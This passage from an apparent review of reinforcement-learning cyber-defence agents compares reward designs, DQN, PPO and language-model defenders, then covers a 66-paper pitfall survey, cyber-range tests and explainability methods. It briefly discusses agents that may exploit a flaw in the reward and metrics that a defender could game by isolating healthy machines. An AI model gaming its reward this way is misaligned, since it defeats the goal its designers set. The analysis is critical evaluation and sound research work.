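In Yawning Titan, PPO agents trained on the best sparse reward let the attacker hold about a third as many machines as agents trained on the complex dense reward did (2.00 compared with 6.21). Most of that gap comes from the larger networks. With 50 machines, the attacker held 6.58 and 16.06 respectively, but with two machines the complex dense reward was slightly better.

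The gap in MiniCAGE is much smaller. A score of 1.29 instead of 1.41 means 0.12 fewer machines per step, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51). The default reward was therefore not much worse on this measure, even though its designers had to set many more numbers.

The DQN results mostly agree. The sparse positive and sparse combined rewards again had the best averages in both gyms, and the differences in MiniCAGE were again small. Bates and colleagues state that one of these two rewards produced the best DQN agents in every Yawning Titan configuration, but their tables contain exceptions. When the defender moved first, the dense negative reward did best, with a score of 0.77, compared with 1.25 for sparse combined and 2.12 for sparse positive. The confidence intervals are wide, so this difference could be due to chance. On the two-machine network,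 both dense rewards were also ahead by a few hundredths.

Despite its name, the sparse positive reward can come often. Each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so an agent can earn points straight away and keep earning them for as long as it holds the attacker off. With the sparse negative reward in Yawning Titan, by contrast, the agent gets no feedback until the attacker has taken every machine, which happens less often as the agent improves.

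The researchers also tested whether agents learn more easily from positive rewards. They lowered the sparse positive reward by one point, so the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, and on a ten-machine network it did nearly as well as before. A dense reward that gave a point for every clean machine did about as badly as the one that took away a point for every compromised machine. The structure of the reward therefore seems to matter more than its sign.

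Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards are always better. A robot learning to assemble a machine, for example, starts with the machine in pieces and might try actions for a long time before earning any reward. The sparse positive reward is also practical mainly in a simulator, because nobody can be sure that every machine on a live network is clean.

### What the agents learned to do

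In Yawning Titan, PPO agents trained on the sparse positive reward learned very simple policies. They restored a machine at all 100 steps of the episode when the attacker moved first, and placed a decoy at 99 steps when the defender moved first. These policies work very well in the simulated network, where the reward does not penalise restoring a machine. In an office, the restoring policy would wipe somebody's computer at every step, even when nobody was attacking.

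The complex dense reward subtracts half a point for each restore, and agents trained on it restored a machine on 81 steps when the attacker moved first. That is still a lot, but the penalty may have had some effect.

In MiniCAGE the pattern was reversed. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored machines 66 times per episode, and those trained on the default reward did so 86 times, even though only the default reward penalises a restore. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly without a penalty. In MiniCAGE, though, the sparse positive agents were sparing only in comparison with the default agents, since they still restored a machine in two-thirds of all steps.

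The agents also restored different machines. The table gives averages per 100-step episode:

| | Sparse positive | Sparse combined | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores of user machines | 62.93 | 62.86 | 16.31 |
| Restores of enterprise machines | 3.01 | 5.18 | 57.36 |
| Times the attacker gained high privileges on user machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| The same on enterprise machines | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
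| The same on the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Successful disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |

The default reward partly explains this. It subtracts 0.1 for each step that a user machine stays compromised, 1 for each step that an enterprise machine does, and 1 for each restore. If we ignore what the attacker does next, restoring a machine increases the total reward only if the compromise would otherwise have lasted more than ten steps on a user machine, or more than one on an enterprise machine.

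But the attacker has to go through a user machine to reach the enterprise subnet, so leaving it on a user machine saves a point now but can lose several later. A DQN or PPO agent could in principle learn this, but the agents trained with the default reward mostly left user machines alone and fought the attacker in the enterprise subnet. The agents trained with the sparse reward kept the attacker close to where it entered the network.

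A penalty can also teach agents the restraint their designers want. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes PPO agents in a gym with simulated users. The agents learned to restore machines and block traffic less often because the reward penalised the disruption these actions caused users. The sparse rewards in MiniCAGE have no term for users. If an agent trained on one of them leaves a busy machine running, it does so as a side effect of how it fights the attacker, and it could behave differently against another attacker.

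### Where the default reward did better

Agents trained with the default reward did better in the last row of the table. The attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode against sparse positive agents and 0.03 times against default agents. If an organisation's operational server runs a production line or a hospital's records, this difference could easily matter more than a few extra compromised machines elsewhere.

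The default reward subtracts 10 for each disruption, which gave agents a strong incentive to prevent them. But a penalty alone was not enough to stop disruptions. Sparse combined agents lost a point for each one and still allowed 2.56 per episode. Sparse negative agents, whose reward depended only on disruptions, allowed 4.93, the most of any group. An agent has to learn which earlier actions prevent a disruption, and this is hard when the reward arrives only at the end of the attack.

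The default reward also did better in the worst 5% of cases. PPO agents trained on it had a ground-truth score of 2.02, compared with 3.11 for those trained on the sparse positive reward (lower is better). For DQNs, the scores were 2.32 and 2.97. Bates and colleagues say in their abstract that suitable sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies. That is true in Yawning Titan, but not in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two gyms.

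The researchers also scored the sparse agents with the default reward. The median sparse positive result was slightly better than the median default result (−0.97 per step compared with −1.09), but the mean was clearly worse (−1.37 compared with −0.99). A minority of very bad results would produce this pattern. Bates and colleagues attribute it to disruptions of the operational server, but the published counts don't support this. An extra 0.25 disruptions per episode, at 10 points each, would lower the score by 2.5 points, but the means differ by 38 points per episode. Either something else lowered the scores or the counts come from a different selection of agents.

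Bates and colleagues raise the possibility that the best way to protect the server at any cost is to sacrifice the enterprise machines and keep the attacker busy there. They consider this untenable for a real organisation, and for most it probably is, since those machines may hold payroll or customer data, but some owners might accept it in an emergency. The choice depends on what each machine is for, and neither the sparse reward nor the ground-truth score includes that information. The owner would have to put it into the reward or add it after training, as *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) attempts.

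### How long is a simulated step?

An agent in a cyber gym chooses an action at every step, but a step in Yawning Titan or MiniCAGE has no length in seconds, so the simulation doesn't show how quickly the agent would respond to a real attack. The simulated attacker waits while the agent chooses an action and the action takes effect. Real attackers don't wait for their turn, and the Yawning Titan agents did much worse on average when the order of turns was random.

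In the fourth CAGE challenge, some actions take several steps to finish. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator silently discards any order sent to an agent that is still busy with an earlier one. If the discarded order was to restore a machine, the simulator still subtracts a point. The documented observations don't include whether an agent is busy, so a designer who relies on them could easily count orders as completed actions.

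The leading open-source defenders avoid this problem by checking first. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in one of them, the PPO-based KEEP, it lost about 100 more points per episode than its usual loss of about 191. Almost all of the extra loss came from restores that never happened.

The challenge's published reward tables also omit the one-point penalty for restores, although it makes up 41% of KEEP's usual loss. An agent trained in the simulator still learns from this penalty, so it may avoid restoring machines for a reason its designers can't find in the documentation.

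Measuring responsiveness properly requires a network where actions take real time. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained defenders directly on eight virtual machines running real software, while programs imitated users and attackers. The defender received new data every five seconds and could isolate or reboot a machine, increase logging, set a trap or wait. Isolating a machine cut off its simulated users. An episode of 100 steps lasted about eight minutes.

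At that pace, training is very slow. Bates and colleagues trained each MiniCAGE agent for 2.5 million steps, which would take about 145 days on one such network. Du and Kiekintveld ran eight copies of the network for three days, which allows at most about 415,000 steps. They compared two descendants of the DQN, Rainbow and IQN, with a method that learns to predict how the network will behave and then practises on its own predictions. The table gives the average number of points lost per episode, for attacker progress and disruption to users together:

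| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer (practises on predictions) | 48 | 38 |
| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
| IQN | 118 | 84 |
| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| No defence | 178 | 285 |

Rainbow clearly beat the hand-written rules against the cautious attacker, which withdraws from a machine when it suspects a trap. Against the opportunistic attacker, Rainbow led by only 12 points, which is less than the variation between training runs, so the rules may be about as good. This comparison matters because earlier studies of response agents often didn't test them against a simple rule.

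FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow. Part of its advantage may come from extra information, since it learned during training to predict the attacker's next move from records of the attacker's actual moves. A simpler version without that feature lost 78 and 58 points, still fewer than Rainbow. When every step takes five real seconds, a method that needs fewer steps has a large advantage over a DQN, even though a DQN can reuse its stored experience.

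Training an agent in a simulator and then moving it to another network is faster but less reliable. Du and Kiekintveld cite a test in which agents trained in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, succeeded only 66% of the time on a matching network of virtual machines. Their own network avoids that move, but its users and two attackers are scripted. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that chooses its responses by reinforcement learning. Conventional playbooks already isolate and restore machines in production without waiting for a person.

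### DQN, PPO and language models in 2026

PPO is more common than DQN for these agents, but the evidence doesn't clearly favour it. In Bates and colleagues' experiments, DQNs had lower average scores than PPO in Yawning Titan under all five rewards. In MiniCAGE, PPO was slightly better under three of the four rewards. The experiments used mostly default settings for both methods, so tuning could change which one does better.

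*ROAM* (2026) compares DQN and PPO on a defence for electricity grids that keeps changing parts of the system, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. The DQN trained up to 4.5 times faster because it learned from stored experiences, while PPO had to collect new ones for each update. The DQN also had better average results during training. However, PPO chooses its actions partly at random while training, and its final policy behaved very differently, so those averages may understate how good it became.

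Language models are a newer alternative. They need no training on the particular network, and they can generate an explanation for each action, although the explanation may be wrong. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested them in the fourth CAGE challenge. A team of five agents running GPT-4o-mini lost an average of 2,547 points, compared with 493 for a team based on KEEP. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the language models did worse than no defence.

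That comparison favored KEEP, which had trained on the challenge's reward. The researchers deliberately left the reward out of the language models' instructions to see how they would handle a realistic incident. The language model was also small, and each experiment covered only two episodes.

A year later, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, found the opposite with larger models. They used Cyberwheel, a gym from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and split the defender into a planner, which picks a subnet to protect every five steps, and an executor, which picks an action at each step. The table gives the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted its target, with the same kind of agent in both roles:

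| Defender | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, retrained for each network | 1.22% | 5.10% | 15.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.60% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.45% | 5.75% | 14.10% |

The two larger models did much better than PPO, and they didn't need retraining as the network grew. The smallest model was worse than PPO on two of the three networks. When the 70B model served only as the planner and PPO chose the actions, disruptions were still 9.25% on the largest network. Choosing individual actions therefore seems to have mattered more than choosing the subnet.

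These results come from 20 episodes per configuration, with one random seed and a scripted attacker. The simulator's reward subtracts 10 points for isolating a healthy machine, but the published measures count only the attacker's successes and failures, so a model could score very well on them while isolating half the company's machines. Reporting how many healthy machines each defender isolated would make the comparison much more useful.

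Speed is the other concern because, unlike a turn-based simulator, an attacker on a live network would not wait for the model's answer. Castro and colleagues' language-model team took about 104 times as long to run as the trained team. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) reports about 3.7 seconds per response for a small security model on a powerful processor, compared with milliseconds for PPO. Newer models aren't necessarily faster. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a commercial language-model agent playing a real-time game took a median of more than five seconds per decision. At that speed, it would often have missed the next update on Du and Kiekintveld's network.

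How much this matters depends on the attack. Elicha and Lopez's system for industrial devices needed about half a minute or more to respond, so a few extra seconds would have been worthwhile if they led to a better action. But even a good response could come too late against an attacker that spreads to a new machine every second or two.

A designer can avoid the delay by using the language model only during training. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) proposes using a language model to design the rewards. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) keep the gym's reward but add a small bonus when a PPO agent takes an action that a language model recommended for a newly compromised machine. The bonus is at most 0.01 points, which limits the harm bad advice can do, and the deployed agent doesn't need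 the language model.

Martinez and colleagues tested this in the first two CAGE challenges, against two attackers in each. Agents with the bonus learned faster than ordinary PPO agents. In the second challenge, after 100,000 training steps against the attacker that heads straight for the operational server, they were losing 61 points per episode, while ordinary PPO agents were losing 90. By the end of training, that gap had shrunk to under four points. The final gap was similarly small in two of the other three settings and 18 points in the third, so the bonus mainly saved training time.

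## What a review of 66 studies found wrong with the evidence

Several of the studies covered so far trained each agent only once, and several tested a defender against a single scripted attacker. McFadden and colleagues looked for problems like these in their 2026 review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity. They defined 11 common mistakes and omissions, which they call pitfalls, and found at least two in every paper, with an average of 5.8.

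A pitfall gives readers less reason to trust a paper's result, though it doesn't make the conclusion false. The review's own experiments give some idea of how much a few of the pitfalls can affect results.

### How the researchers chose and graded the papers

The researchers searched three databases of academic papers and found 1,603 papers after removing duplicates. They kept 363 that had appeared in a leading conference or journal, or that came from a reputable publisher and averaged more than ten citations a year. They then removed papers that were very short, not in English or off topic. Each paper also had to apply deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem as its main contribution. This left 66 papers from 2018 to 2025.

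Fifteen of the 66 studies are about intrusion detection, including those by Lopez-Martin and colleagues and by dos Santos and colleagues. Seven are about defending networks autonomously. The rest cover other security problems, such as disguising malware and finding flaws in web applications.

The review excluded systems with several learning agents, so its figures don't cover designs like Tellache and colleagues' detector or the teams of defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge. It also excluded tabular Q-learning.

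Two reviewers independently graded every paper on each pitfall as present, partially present or not present. They gave the same grade 81.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.712. They discussed their disagreements and chose the milder grade when the evidence was ambiguous.

At least five of the 66 papers share an author with the review. Even if the reviewers were too lenient with those five, the overall rates would change only slightly.

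### The 11 pitfalls

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Present | Partially present | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy convergence | No clear evidence that training had settled | 42.4% | 28.8% | 71.2% |
| Hyperparameter reporting | Missing details of the training settings | 31.8% | 36.4% | 68.2% |
| Variance analysis | No adequate account of variation between training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% | 66.7% |
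| Partial observability | No allowance for information hidden from the agent | 30.3% | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| MDP specification | Unclear states, actions, rewards or transitions | 6.1% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| Non-stationarity | No adequate allowance for changing conditions | 34.9% | 19.7% | 54.6% |
| Gain attribution | Gains that may come from the set-up, not from learning | 22.7% | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| Application motivation | Too little reason to prefer reinforcement learning to a simpler method | 12.1% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
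| Environment complexity | An oversimplified environment | 18.2% | 22.7% | 40.9% |
| Modelling correctness | An MDP that doesn't match the security problem | 25.8% | 9.1% | 34.9% |
| Underlying assumptions | Requirements that a real organisation couldn't meet | 15.2% | 13.6% | 28.8% |

The average of 5.8 counts a partial case the same as a full one. Counting only full cases gives an average of about 3.0 per paper, which is still high but less alarming.

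The reviewers judged that 59.1% of the papers used sufficiently realistic environments, 71.2% made realistic assumptions about deployment, and 65.2% modelled their problem correctly. Incorrect modelling includes treating unrelated records as a sequence, which is why the review recommends contextual bandits for some detectors. The share with realistic environments may be lower among the papers on network defence, because a program that looks for flaws in websites can practise on real software, whereas a network defender also needs realistic users and attackers.

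McFadden and colleagues did not publish grades for individual papers, because they wanted to criticise habits rather than people. The rate of each problem in intrusion detection alone is therefore unknown. Of the 66 papers, 51 are on other subjects, and these could in theory include all 47 that lacked clear evidence of convergence. The findings are more useful as a list of things to check in an intrusion study than as an estimate of how common each problem is in such studies.

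### Unfinished training and lucky runs

Training has converged when the agent's policy stops changing much. Of the 47 papers that didn't adequately show convergence, 28 gave no evidence of it and 19 gave only some. Readers can't tell whether the agents in these papers converged.

McFadden and colleagues showed why this matters with an experiment in MiniCAGE, the 13-machine cyber gym. They trained 20 PPO agents with the default settings and 20 with each of three variations that changed one setting. After 2.5 million steps, the default agents and those in one variation had roughly levelled off. The agents in the other two variations, which changed the learning rate or the discount factor, were still improving, and their results varied more between runs. Ranking the four setups then would have compared some agents before they had finished improving.

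Bates and colleagues also trained their MiniCAGE agents for 2.5 million steps, mostly with default settings. Their PPO agents that used the gym's usual reward had therefore probably converged, but the experiment provides little evidence about their DQNs.

Two agents trained with identical settings can also turn out quite differently, because the initial weights, the exploration and often the environment involve chance. A single run may be lucky, or so unlucky that researchers reject a good method. Of the 66 papers, 38 didn't consider this and six did so only in part. The review recommends at least five training runs, and preferably 20 or 50.

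Five runs may be too few. In another of the review's experiments, an agent called Link searched web applications for cross-site scripting flaws and found an average of 75.2% of them over 20 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 59.4% to 90.9%. If the results varied as much, five runs would give an interval more than twice as wide.

The review overstates the result of this experiment. When the researchers changed Link's state so that certain situations could no longer be confused, the average rose to 85.3%, which they call a significant improvement. But the new interval (76.7% to 94.0%) overlaps the old one so much that chance could explain the difference.

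Repeated runs can take a long time for agents that train on live machines, but they shouldn't for a small detector. Alavizadeh and colleagues' best training run took about 17 minutes, so 20 runs would have taken less than six hours on the same computer. Those runs would have shown whether the 2.3-point gap between the results for two discount factors was real.

### What a defender can't see

A problem in which the agent sees only part of the state is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the agent receives an observation instead of the full state. Forty of the 66 papers had such a problem and didn't fully deal with it, including eight that acknowledged it but did nothing about it. This rate is less certain than the others because the two reviewers initially disagreed on 27% of the papers, more than for any other pitfall.

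In Du and Kiekintveld's network of eight virtual machines, the defender sees how many alerts each machine has raised, whether the machine is running and whether any trap has gone off, but not whether an attacker controls the machine. An administrator's routine health check looks the same as an attacker scanning for open services, and a backup job may connect to a server while the attacker is also connected. An agent that misreads these signs could isolate the wrong machine or wait too long.

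Besides adding recent observations to the state, designers can use a network with memory, such as an LSTM. If the health check happens every morning, for example, an agent with a long enough memory could learn to ignore it. Memory doesn't help with an attack that the sensors never recorded.

Some simulators have the opposite problem and give the agent information that no real defender would have, such as a list of compromised machines. The 25 specialists at a workshop summarised in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) called these "magic" observations. The web shop's agents relied on similar information.

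MiniCAGE is somewhat more realistic. Its defender has to investigate a machine to learn more about the attacker's access, and 5% of exploits don't show up in the defender's immediate observations. However, the review's description of it doesn't mention false alerts from ordinary users, which are a large part of what makes defending a working network difficult.

### A different turn order or a different attacker

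McFadden and colleagues also used MiniCAGE to test what happens when conditions change after training. The scores come from the gym's default reward, which only subtracts points, so a perfect score is zero. In the first experiment, the researchers changed who moved first:

| Who moved first in training | Attacker first in the test | Defender first in the test | Random order in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
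| Attacker | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

The scores of agents trained to move first fell from −17.2 to −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained with the attacker moving first lost only about five points when the order was reversed. Training with a random order helped, but training with the attacker first gave clearly better scores in two of the three tests and about the same score in the third. Varying the training conditions is therefore not always the best way to prepare an agent for varied conditions.

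The review's main text has the defender moving first in the original version of the task, but its appendix has the attacker moving first.

The other experiment changed the attacker. The direct attacker heads straight for the operational server, and the wandering attacker tries to take over the whole network on the way:

| Attacker in training | Direct attacker in the test | Wandering attacker in the test | Both in the test |
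|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Wandering | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The scores of agents trained against the direct attacker fell from −19.0 to −104.1 when they faced the wandering one. About half of this 85-point fall is because the wandering attacker is harder to stop. Even agents trained against it scored only −61.0. The other half comes from training against the wrong opponent.

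Agents trained against both attackers avoided the worst results, but they did worse against each attacker than the agents that had specialised in it. McFadden and colleagues say the agents trained against both also beat the specialists when the test included both attackers. They did beat the wandering-attacker specialists, but their lead over the direct-attacker specialists was only 1.2 points, well within the margin of error. The test included no unfamiliar attacker, so it doesn't show how these agents would cope with one.

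The agents in these experiments used PPO, so a DQN's performance might drop more or less than theirs when conditions change. None of the review's experiments tested an intrusion detector. An intruder can also attack a learned policy by behaving in ways that lead the agent to make bad decisions.

### The gap between a simulator and a real network

An easy test can hide a large difference between agents. McFadden and colleagues trained two groups of agents to find SQL injection flaws, one on web pages that didn't filter user input and the other on a mixture of filtered and unfiltered pages. Both groups found nearly 89% of the flaws on unfiltered pages, but on filtered pages the group with mixed training found 41.1% and the other found 29.8%.

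Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The "virtualisation gap" covers differences in the machines, users and attackers. The "modelling gap" covers the way a designer turns a network's activity into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. An exact copy of a company's network would close only the virtualisation gap. An agent trained on it could still have a reward that didn't account for users, or be trained as if a ten-minute restore took no longer than a scan.

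Time is especially hard to model. Hicks and colleagues point out that many gyms end an episode after a fixed number of steps, but an intruder may stay hidden for months before acting. An agent never trained on such a long attack can't learn that an early, minor response might have prevented it.

### Trained defenders on 37 running machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured how well simulator-trained agents worked on 37 virtual machines running real software. Programs imitated office staff, and an automated attacker had two hours to break in. One version of the attacker took the shortest route to the payroll server, while the other explored the network more freely. The defending agent checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the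 network.

At each step, the defender's cost was

cost = (confidentiality + integrity) of each compromised machine + availability of each machine shut down

The organisers had rated each machine from 1 to 5 on these three qualities. The penalty for cutting a machine off was half the penalty for shutting it down. For the payroll server, the penalty was 7 per step if the attacker took it and 5 if the defender shut it down. If we ignore the attacker's later moves, shutting the server down as a precaution is worthwhile only if the chance of losing it is above about 71%. An agent that acts on every alert will often shut it down when the chance is much lower.

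The researchers compared two agents trained with PPO. One had accurate alerts during training, while the other had false alerts and missed attacks, each at a rate of 1%. They also tested a simple rule that responded to every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people with experience of analysing logs. These are the average total costs with simulated staff at work, so lower is better:

| Defender | Attacker taking the shortest route | Exploring attacker |
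|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| PPO, accurate alerts in training | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| PPO, imperfect alerts in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The PPO agent trained with accurate alerts did worse than the simple rule. It was fairly good at keeping the attacker out. On the shortest route, its penalty for compromised machines was 1,435, about half the penalty for doing nothing. But it received another 11,770 in penalties for disabling machines, often because of false alerts caused by ordinary staff.

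Training with imperfect alerts cut the total cost by 56% against one attacker and 40% against the other. A small amount of error in training made a large difference on running machines, which is good evidence for taking partial observability seriously. The actual rate of false alerts was about 3.3% for each kind of attack step, so training with more errors might have helped further.

Only the agent trained with imperfect alerts had a lower total cost than the rule, although Nyberg and colleagues state in their abstract that the learned agents were more efficient overall.

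Against the attacker that took the shortest route, no defender scored better than doing nothing. That attacker ignored most of the valuable machines, so almost any defensive action lost more points than it saved. Human defenders came close to the do-nothing score, and against the exploring attacker they did far better than every alternative. Only two people faced the exploring attacker and three faced the shortest-route attacker, so their averages are rough, but their lead of more than 5,700 points over the best agent against the exploring attacker is probably too large to be due to chance.

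The running machines also caused problems that a simulator could easily leave out:

- Some of the defender's commands failed because a message queue was full, but the agents assumed that every command had worked.
- An early version of the command to cut off a machine also stopped that machine from sending alerts, so the agent could no longer see what was happening on it.
- The simulated staff turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The researchers eventually removed this ability, although real staff might well do the same.
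- The attack program malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers thought that the defenders were blocking it. They found the fault only when they compared the defenders with one that did nothing.

The last of these is a case of crediting gains to the wrong cause. McFadden and colleagues recommend a similar check, which is to run the same test on an agent that chooses its actions at random. In their experiment on disguising malware, the random agent did well, which means that much of the trained agents' success came from the actions available to them rather than from what they had learned.

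In the 37-machine test, the researchers removed some machines at random before each attack, and this had no significant effect on any defender's results. Their agents treat the network as a set of related objects, so they don't need a fixed list of machines. Many other simulated defenders need retraining when a network changes size or layout, according to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, which proposes a different way to avoid retraining.

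Nyberg and colleagues still describe their approach as "far from being practical to a real organization", mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts.

### Evidence of use on production networks

None of these studies reports that an organisation uses a DQN, or any other reinforcement learner, to defend a production network. Rice and colleagues know of no such case either.

Some terms can give a different impression. Du and Kiekintveld's title refers to "operational networks", but they explain that these are emulated.

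Even tests on running machines are rare and mostly small. Nyberg and colleagues found only a handful of earlier ones, all on networks of fewer than ten machines. In one, the researchers trained agents with deep Q-learning and PPO directly on a network of four machines, but the network had no users apart from the attacker, so the test couldn't measure how often an agent would interrupt legitimate work.

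British defence research has come somewhat closer to real use. Hicks and colleagues report some success in moving an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware, though this took a lot of engineering. Frazer-Nash (2025), the consultancy that led the research, claims a "world-first demonstration" of autonomous defence on equipment that stood in for a military control system in service.

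Companies and armed forces may use such agents without announcing it, so the lack of published cases doesn't prove there are none. But without published cases, there is no public record of how often a learned defender interrupts real users or how its performance changes over months of service.

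## Explaining why an agent raised an alarm or took a machine offline

In the test on 37 running machines, the learned agents often disabled machines because ordinary staff had set off false alerts. Anyone deciding whether to reconnect such a machine would want to know what evidence led to the decision, what the agent predicted would happen if the machine stayed online, and with what confidence. A DQN doesn't provide this information because it outputs only a list of Q-values.

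Some researchers analyse a trained agent to find which inputs affect its choices. Others restrict the agent from the start to a policy simple enough for a person to read.

### What Q-values leave out

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to isolate a payroll server. Its reward function assigns −5 to the outage and −52 to theft of the payroll data. The agent estimates a Q-value of −5.0 for isolating the server and −5.2 for waiting, so it isolates the server.

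The two scores are nearly equal, but they represent very different outcomes. Isolating the server guarantees a loss of 5, while waiting carries a 10% chance of losing 52 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The decision depends on the probability of theft, which the output doesn't include. If that probability were 9%, waiting would score −4.68 and the agent would leave the server alone.

The scores also don't show what evidence lies behind that 10%. It could be a long run of failed logins or a large upload that was really the monthly backup. An operator who knew about the backup could immediately dismiss the upload as harmless, but only after learning that it was the reason.

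The gap between two actions' scores is a poor measure of the agent's doubt. Two actions may tie because both would work, so the choice hardly matters. A wide gap can be an error if the state is unlike anything in the agent's training. The size of the scores is also a poor guide. In the detectors trained on labelled records, a discount factor of 0.9 added about 7 points to every label's score, whether or not the label was right.

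Designers can recover some of the missing information by training several networks and comparing their Q-values, which gives a rough idea of how reliable the values are. IQN, a descendant of DQN, learns the spread of possible returns as well as their average, so it could distinguish a certain loss from a gamble with the same average. Neither method identifies the evidence that led the agent to act.

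### What simulated defenders pay attention to

In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for that evidence in agents trained for the second CAGE challenge, which uses the 13-machine network that MiniCAGE reproduces. The agents used PPO, so they had no Q-values to inspect, but the methods also work on a DQN.

Their defender has a controller that decides which of two specialists should act. One specialist trained against the direct attacker and the other against the wandering attacker. McFadden and colleagues later used the same two attackers.

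The researchers first explained the attackers by recording each one's actions and drawing them as a graph, which showed that the two behaved differently within four steps. From this they derived a rule for the controller that an attacker is the wandering one if it scans two different machines in the first four steps. The rule identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. A second new controller, a simple learner that kept a separate set of estimates for each sequence of observations, did the same. An earlier controller trained with PPO never recognised the wandering attacker in the first four steps.

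The table shows the average number of points lost per 100-step episode:

| Controller | Specialists | Direct attacker | Wandering attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier PPO controller | Earlier | 18.5 | 47.6 |
| Earlier PPO controller | New | 13.1 | 21.2 |
| Four-step rule | New | 13.1 | 17.3 |
| Simple learner | New | 13.0 | 17.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the new specialists. The rule saved about four more points against the wandering attacker and almost none against the direct one.

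The controller could also be fragile, because it applies the rule once and then keeps the same specialist for the whole episode. The specialist for the direct attacker lost 13 points against that attacker and 270 against the other, so a new kind of attacker that caused the rule to select the wrong specialist could do a lot of damage. The earlier controller chose again at every step. It picked the right specialist only 43% of the time against the wandering attacker, yet the team lost only 21 points, so brief mistakes seem to matter much less than ones that last the whole episode.

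### Removing evidence and sharing out credit

To explain the specialist agents' behavior, Foley and colleagues sorted the agents' observations into three groups: how much access the attacker has to each machine, whether the attacker has scanned it, and whether the defender's last action worked. They then removed one group at a time (ablation) and measured how much worse the agents did.

The specialist for the wandering attacker normally lost about 18 points. Without the scan information it lost 45, and without the access information it lost 781. Two versions of the specialist for the direct attacker encoded the state of each machine differently. When they couldn't tell whether their last action had worked, one lost 30 points instead of 14 and the other lost 41 instead of 13.

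The last result makes sense because restoring a machine sometimes fails in this simulator. An agent that doesn't account for this may move on and leave the attacker in place. The agents on the 37 running machines had this problem because they treated every command as successful.

The researchers' other method was SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Suppose an agent's average score for isolating a machine is 4.0. Knowing only about failed logins would raise it to 5.0, knowing only about a new outgoing connection would raise it to 4.5, and knowing both raises it to 7.2. SHAP adds the two pieces of evidence in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

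- The failed logins add 1.0 if they come first and 2.7 if they come second, so their credit is 1.85.
- The connection adds 0.5 if it comes first and 2.2 if it comes second, so its credit is 1.35.

The credits add up to 3.2, the difference between 4.0 and 7.2. They are more useful to an operator than the 7.2 alone, but they don't show that neither piece of evidence mattered much without the other.

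For every specialist, SHAP ranked the attacker's access first and scans second, with the result of the last action third where the agent used it. Ablation produced a different ranking for one version of the specialist for the direct attacker, whose reward fell most when the scan information was removed. The two methods can disagree because SHAP measures changes in the agent's output, while ablation measures changes in reward. An input that rarely affects the output may still be vital at a few moments. Ablation also tends to give an agent inputs unlike any it met in training, so some of the lost reward may come from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the missing information.

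Foley and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents were defending the network or exploiting a flaw in the reward. They took the importance of access information as a sign that the agents "are aware that they need to remove the attackers from hosts". This evidence isn't enough to show this, because the reward subtracts points for each machine on which the attacker has administrator access, so an agent exploiting the reward would also rely on access information. The MiniCAGE agents that neglected user machines and fought the attacker in the enterprise subnet would probably pass this test.

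These results also describe each agent's behaviour over many episodes. An operator who wants to know why an agent disconnected a particular machine needs to see how much each input contributed to that decision. SHAP can calculate those contributions, but the researchers didn't test whether operators would understand them.

### A policy made of thresholds

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, made the policy itself readable, so it needs no separate explanation. Their method learns from simulated rewards but uses no Q-values or neural network, so it isn't deep Q-learning.

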